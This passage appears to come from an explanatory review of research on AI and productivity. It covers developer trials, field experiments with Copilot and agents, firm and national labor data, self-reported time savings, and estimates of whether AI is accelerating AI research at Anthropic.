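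A trial's results can depend heavily on which tasks developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time on five of them but makes no difference to the others. Across all ten tasks, AI saves 25% of the time. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, the measured saving will be zero.

The time records were also less reliable than before. Some developers now started an agent on one task and worked on another while it ran, which made it hard to tell how long either task took. Others left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers tended to abandon the slowest tasks, the recorded times would make work without AI look faster than it was.

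In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) tried to estimate from the published data how much the missing tasks could matter. The speed-up was 6% across the whole sample, 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer whom AI helped most. TFD then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that they resembled the most favorable part of the sample, which gave a speed-up of about 20%.

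TFD uses assumptions that favor a large speed-up and does not present 20% as a best guess. The true figure could also be higher, because the method can only extrapolate from work that developers were willing to submit, and a task that goes from 20 hours to 2 is far outside that range. METR itself concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the trial provides very little evidence of how much more.

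### Experiments that found gains

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues hired 95 programmers through Upwork and asked each one to write a basic web server in JavaScript. They randomly gave some of them Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The programmers with Copilot took 55.8% less time, with a confidence interval of 21% to 89%. Becker and colleagues point out that the task was unlike most software work. Participants started from scratch, could see the tests their program had to pass, and were writing something that had probably appeared many times in models' training data.

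*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2025) combines field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, which gave randomly chosen developers Copilot for their ordinary work. Across 4,867 developers, those using it completed about 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could be as low as 6% or as high as 46%. Lobentanzer quotes lower estimates for two of the companies, 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture, and notes that many developers did not use the tool they were offered.

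The "tasks" in these experiments are pull requests, and a developer can submit the same work as one large pull request or two small ones. If Copilot encourages people to split up their work, the count rises without any gain in productivity. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before randomization, but this meant a much smaller sample.

In a field experiment with social scientists, the measured gain depended on which output was counted. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that 400 researchers given free access to its coding agent, Claude Code, started 14% more empirical projects over six months than a control group, but did not submit or post more papers. The extra projects may still lead to papers, since six months is a short time to finish one. Free access increased AI use only modestly, with 42% of those who got it using AI for data analysis,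 compared with 35% of the control group. The experiment measures the effect of offering the tool, which is therefore probably smaller than the effect of using it.

The gains were large for writing. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. The tasks required no knowledge of a particular company or client, and nobody relied on the results.

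*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) found both gains and losses among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On a set of 18 product-development tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers also designed a business case that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong, whose answer depended on combining figures from a spreadsheet with details from interviews. Consultants who used AI on that case were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

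The "jagged frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do. Two tasks that look equally difficult to a person may fall on opposite sides of it. The business case cannot show how often this happens in consulting, because the researchers chose it to make the AI fail and the boundary has moved since GPT-4. But people who can't tell where the boundary lies will sometimes use AI where it does harm, as the developers in METR's study apparently did.

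Gains from AI note-taking have been small among physicians. A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, which Lobentanzer summarizes, assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI note-taking tools or to neither. One tool cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%, and the other had no clear effect. The physicians used the tools in only about a third of visits.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity, ten of them randomized. Each result was expressed as a standardized effect, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory figure was clearly above zero. The studies differ in more than their setting,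 but the pattern fits the contrast between the Copilot experiment and METR's first trial.

Maier and colleagues found that the pooled effect did not grow as they added studies from 2022 to 2025, and they take this as a sign that better models may not be the main source of gains. A running average is a poor test of this because older studies still count toward it, and because a shift from laboratory tasks to real projects could hide an improvement in the tools.

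### Whether a better model helps more

A more direct test is to give people different models for the same work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (one that further trains an existing model) run as fast as possible. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. METR calls this a 1.8-fold speed-up, or 45% less time.

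The design solves two problems of the late-2025 trial, since participants can't withhold a task that METR has set and nobody has to work without AI. But because everyone used AI, the pilot cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also used a single task with an easily measured result, the kind of work on which models do best.

The two models were released only four months apart, so the gain is surprisingly large compared with Hua's finding that access to Fable 5 made no clear difference to the share of developers' work that projects merged. Both results can be true if Hua is right that developers mostly give agents work that older models could already do. In METR's task, by contrast, a better model could help more because participants could keep making the script faster.

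An earlier experiment found much slower progress. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 models or no AI, and estimated that each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Participants worked in a simple chat window on tasks that took 26 minutes on average, so the models had little chance to work as agents. Newer models produced better work on their own, but the people using them did not hand in better work. Merali's explanation is that people stop improving their work once they think it is good enough.

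## Workplace records, surveys and national data

Researchers can use company records to track thousands of workers for months. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company. The company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Workers got the assistant at different times, in a staggered rollout, so the economists could compare those who already had it with those still waiting. The order was not random, so the comparison assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate.

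With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least experienced gained about 30%, while the most experienced gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The economists think novices learned the best workers' habits through the assistant, which would also explain why the experts had little to learn from it.

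Productivity is relatively easy to measure in customer support. A resolved issue is close to what the company wants to produce, and one person usually handles the whole chat, whereas more people work on a piece of software.

### Why faster coding need not mean more software

If a tool makes a share s of a job k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose writing code takes up 30% of a job and AI makes the coding three times faster. Out of every 100 minutes, the 30 spent on code shrink to 10, so the job takes 80 minutes and is 1.25 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the job would be only 1.43 times faster. The gain is smaller if faster coding creates more work for somebody else. If reviewing the code used to take 20 of the 100 minutes and now takes 30, the job takes 90 minutes and is 1.11 times faster.

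Something like this seems to have happened at many firms. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data on about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from Jellyfish, which makes software that tracks engineering teams' activity. The records run from January 2021 to March 2026 and cover code, calendars and issues, the tickets teams use to assign work. Chen and Stratton compared firms before and after they adopted AI tools, using firms that adopted later or not at all as a control group. They studied assistants, which suggest code as a programmer works, separately from agents.

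| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Issues and whole projects completed | small rise, not significant | small rise, not significant |

The estimates for agents rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed work. Firms might have been completing bigger issues rather than more of them, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

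They attribute the shortfall to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. That fits METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that pass the tests. How quickly a team decides what to build can also limit output. The estimates are still consistent with an output gain of up to 12%, which would be valuable to most firms. Employment did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, and the data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff.

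Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the new version covers 655 firms through August 2026, and cites it as support for the view that developers now produce code faster than they can read it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that large gains in coding led to smaller gains in releases. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, so 0.25 means that additional AI work adds little unless people also do more. Across four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. Usage could stay flat even if apps improved, because people have limited time for apps and a better app may replace a worse one.

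According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, researchers expect better AI to relieve the bottleneck, and many firms are already trying to use it that way. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. It also reports that 47% said their organizations rely on agents to review code those same agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in respondents naming review capacity as the biggest bottleneck. If the reviewing agent makes the same mistakes as the writing agent, firms will release code sooner but with faults that they have yet to discover.

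*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimated that Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests over four months than they would have otherwise. The engineers chose whether to use the tools, and the researchers acknowledge that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

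That result is close to the 26% from the field experiments at three firms, and to Chen and Stratton's 23%. All three figures are increases in pull requests or similar units of code. What happens to the code after developers submit it is less certain. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) noticed that effects tend to shrink as researchers use broader measures. They suspect that AI helps people write new code but helps less, or even slows them down, in long-established projects. No study in their review set out to test this.

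### Google's DORA surveys

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a Google research program that surveys software professionals every year. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in a team's AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% drop in delivery throughput and a 7.2% drop in delivery stability. Throughput is roughly how quickly and often a team gets changes to its users, and stability depends on how often those changes cause failures. DORA suggested that AI had led teams to make larger changes, which are riskier to release. The report also linked AI to better documentation and slightly faster code review.

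In the 2025 report, the link between AI use and throughput had turned positive, while the link with stability was still negative. Better tools could explain the reversal, as could teams learning to use them or a different mix of respondents. But DORA did not assign AI to anyone, so neither year's result shows what AI caused. A team may adopt AI because it is behind schedule, and a well-run team may be quicker both to adopt new tools and to release software. Respondents also rated their own AI use and their team's performance, so their general mood about work can affect both answers.

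### Pay and hours in Denmark

If AI saved workers a great deal of time, the effect might show up in national records of pay and employment. The best evidence comes from Denmark, where the national statistics office can link survey answers to monthly records of earnings and hours. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots should matter most, including software developers, accountants, teachers, journalists and customer support specialists. They then compared changes in pay and hours after ChatGPT's release between workers who adopted chatbots and similar workers who did not.

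They found no effect on either. By December 2024, two years after the release, the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 2%. The 2025 version of the study had put the limit at 1% (FlowingData, 2025), so the update reaches the same conclusion a little less precisely. There was also no effect among daily users or workers who reported large productivity benefits. Employers that encouraged chatbots did not hire or dismiss workers, including those early in their careers, at different rates from other employers.

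In the earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, users reported saving only about 3% of their working hours on average. Even if employers had passed all of that on as higher pay, earnings would have risen by about 3%, not far above the smallest change the study could detect. Employers had little reason to pass it on, because 85% of users spent the saved time on other work tasks. Someone who finishes a report an hour early and starts the next one is more productive but works the same hours for the same salary.

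The Danish records are strong evidence against a large early effect on jobs and pay, but much weaker evidence about productivity. Time savings were uneven. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided a company version and trained people to use it, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, often to better-paid work, but too few did so to change the average. The data end in December 2024, before agents were widely used.

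### Asking people how much time they save

An American survey found savings of a similar size. In November 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked a nationally representative sample of workers how much time generative AI had saved them in the previous week. Users estimated that it had saved them 5.4% of their work hours on average, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who did not use AI, the average saving was 1.4% of hours. These figures are guesses, and developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

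METR's own survey, published in May 2026, produced much larger numbers. METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. It also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Gains in speed and value can differ because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends ten of them using AI to build interactive charts that would have taken 90 hours by hand. The researcher spends the other 30 hours on ordinary work without AI. All of this would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report a threefold gain in speed. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the charts and done 40 hours of ordinary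 work. AI has therefore raised the value of the week's work only if the charts are worth more than the ten hours of ordinary work they replaced.

METR doubts even the value figures. About 2% of the people it emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed. METR also examined seven respondents who had given at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

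The survey also asked about other dates, using the same wording for each. Respondents estimated that their work was worth 1.3 times as much with AI as without it in March 2025 and 2 times as much in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times as much in March 2027. The rise is probably more reliable than the levels, although people who exaggerate AI's current effect may also exaggerate how much it has grown.

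### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, used conversation records instead of a survey. Claude reviewed 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. It estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI saved about 80% of the time. Anthropic then matched the tasks to occupations, weighted them by how much time workers spend on each and how much employers pay for those jobs, and added up the savings. It estimated that if the whole US economy adopted the models available at the time over ten years, labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year, roughly doubling its recent growth rate.

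The main omission is the time people spend after they close the chat. Somebody who gets a draft contract in two minutes may need an hour to check it, and the conversation does not record that hour. The sample is also skewed toward tasks that people expect Claude to do well. And since Claude estimates both times, any error in its estimate of how long human work takes directly affects the result.

In January 2026, Anthropic revised the figure to allow for tasks on which Claude fails, which cut it to between about 1.0 and 1.2 points a year. That is a big correction for one factor, and the revised figure still leaves out the time people spend checking Claude's work. It is best read as an estimate of what could happen if none of the time saved in the chat window were lost in later work. Chen and Stratton's data suggest that in software, a good part of it is lost.

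### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

In August 2025, news stories reported that 95% of corporate AI pilots were failing, a figure from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA, a research initiative at MIT. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. They counted a tool as successfully implemented only if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit.

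According to the report, 60% of organizations looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% ran a pilot and 5% succeeded. The 95% that did not succeed therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, a quarter succeeded. General chatbots did far better, with about 40% of organizations implementing them. The report also describes many employees using personal chatbot accounts for work without any official project.

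A 25% success rate would not be shocking for new business software. The sample was small and not random, and a firm that had not measured its returns could look the same as one that had none. The report can support the claim that by mid-2025, few of the firms it reached could point to a clear return from custom AI tools. It does not show whether the people using AI at those firms were getting more done.

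### Is AI speeding up AI research?

One would expect AI companies to see the largest gains, since their staff know the tools best and have the newest models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026) estimated the possible effect of this increase on research. In every economic model Kwa tried, coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree. That assumption is doubtful, since developers in METR's first trial wrote more code with AI and still took longer to finish their tasks.

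Anthropic has also surveyed its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and judged the survey to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions badly.

To get firmer evidence, a small METR team worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that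 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.

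*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would take far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up labor by a factor of x speeds up discoveries by only √x, so labor must become four to nine times faster. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

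Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the starting point. If the acceleration is 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give a labor speed-up of about threefold before the adjustment for harder ideas. Cotra notes that a tenfold gain is close to what Anthropic's staff report. However, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), those reports came from informal Slack polls, with guesses as high as twelvefold, and METR gave them little weight.

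All of this depends on a benchmark index. The 1.9 figure is a rate of improvement on well-specified tasks with checkable answers, and METR warns that it may not carry over to less defined work. If models have always been somewhat overfitted to benchmarks, their scores would be inflated but would not rise faster. But if Anthropic's training has come to fit the benchmarks more closely over the past year, the index would rise faster even if research had not sped up.
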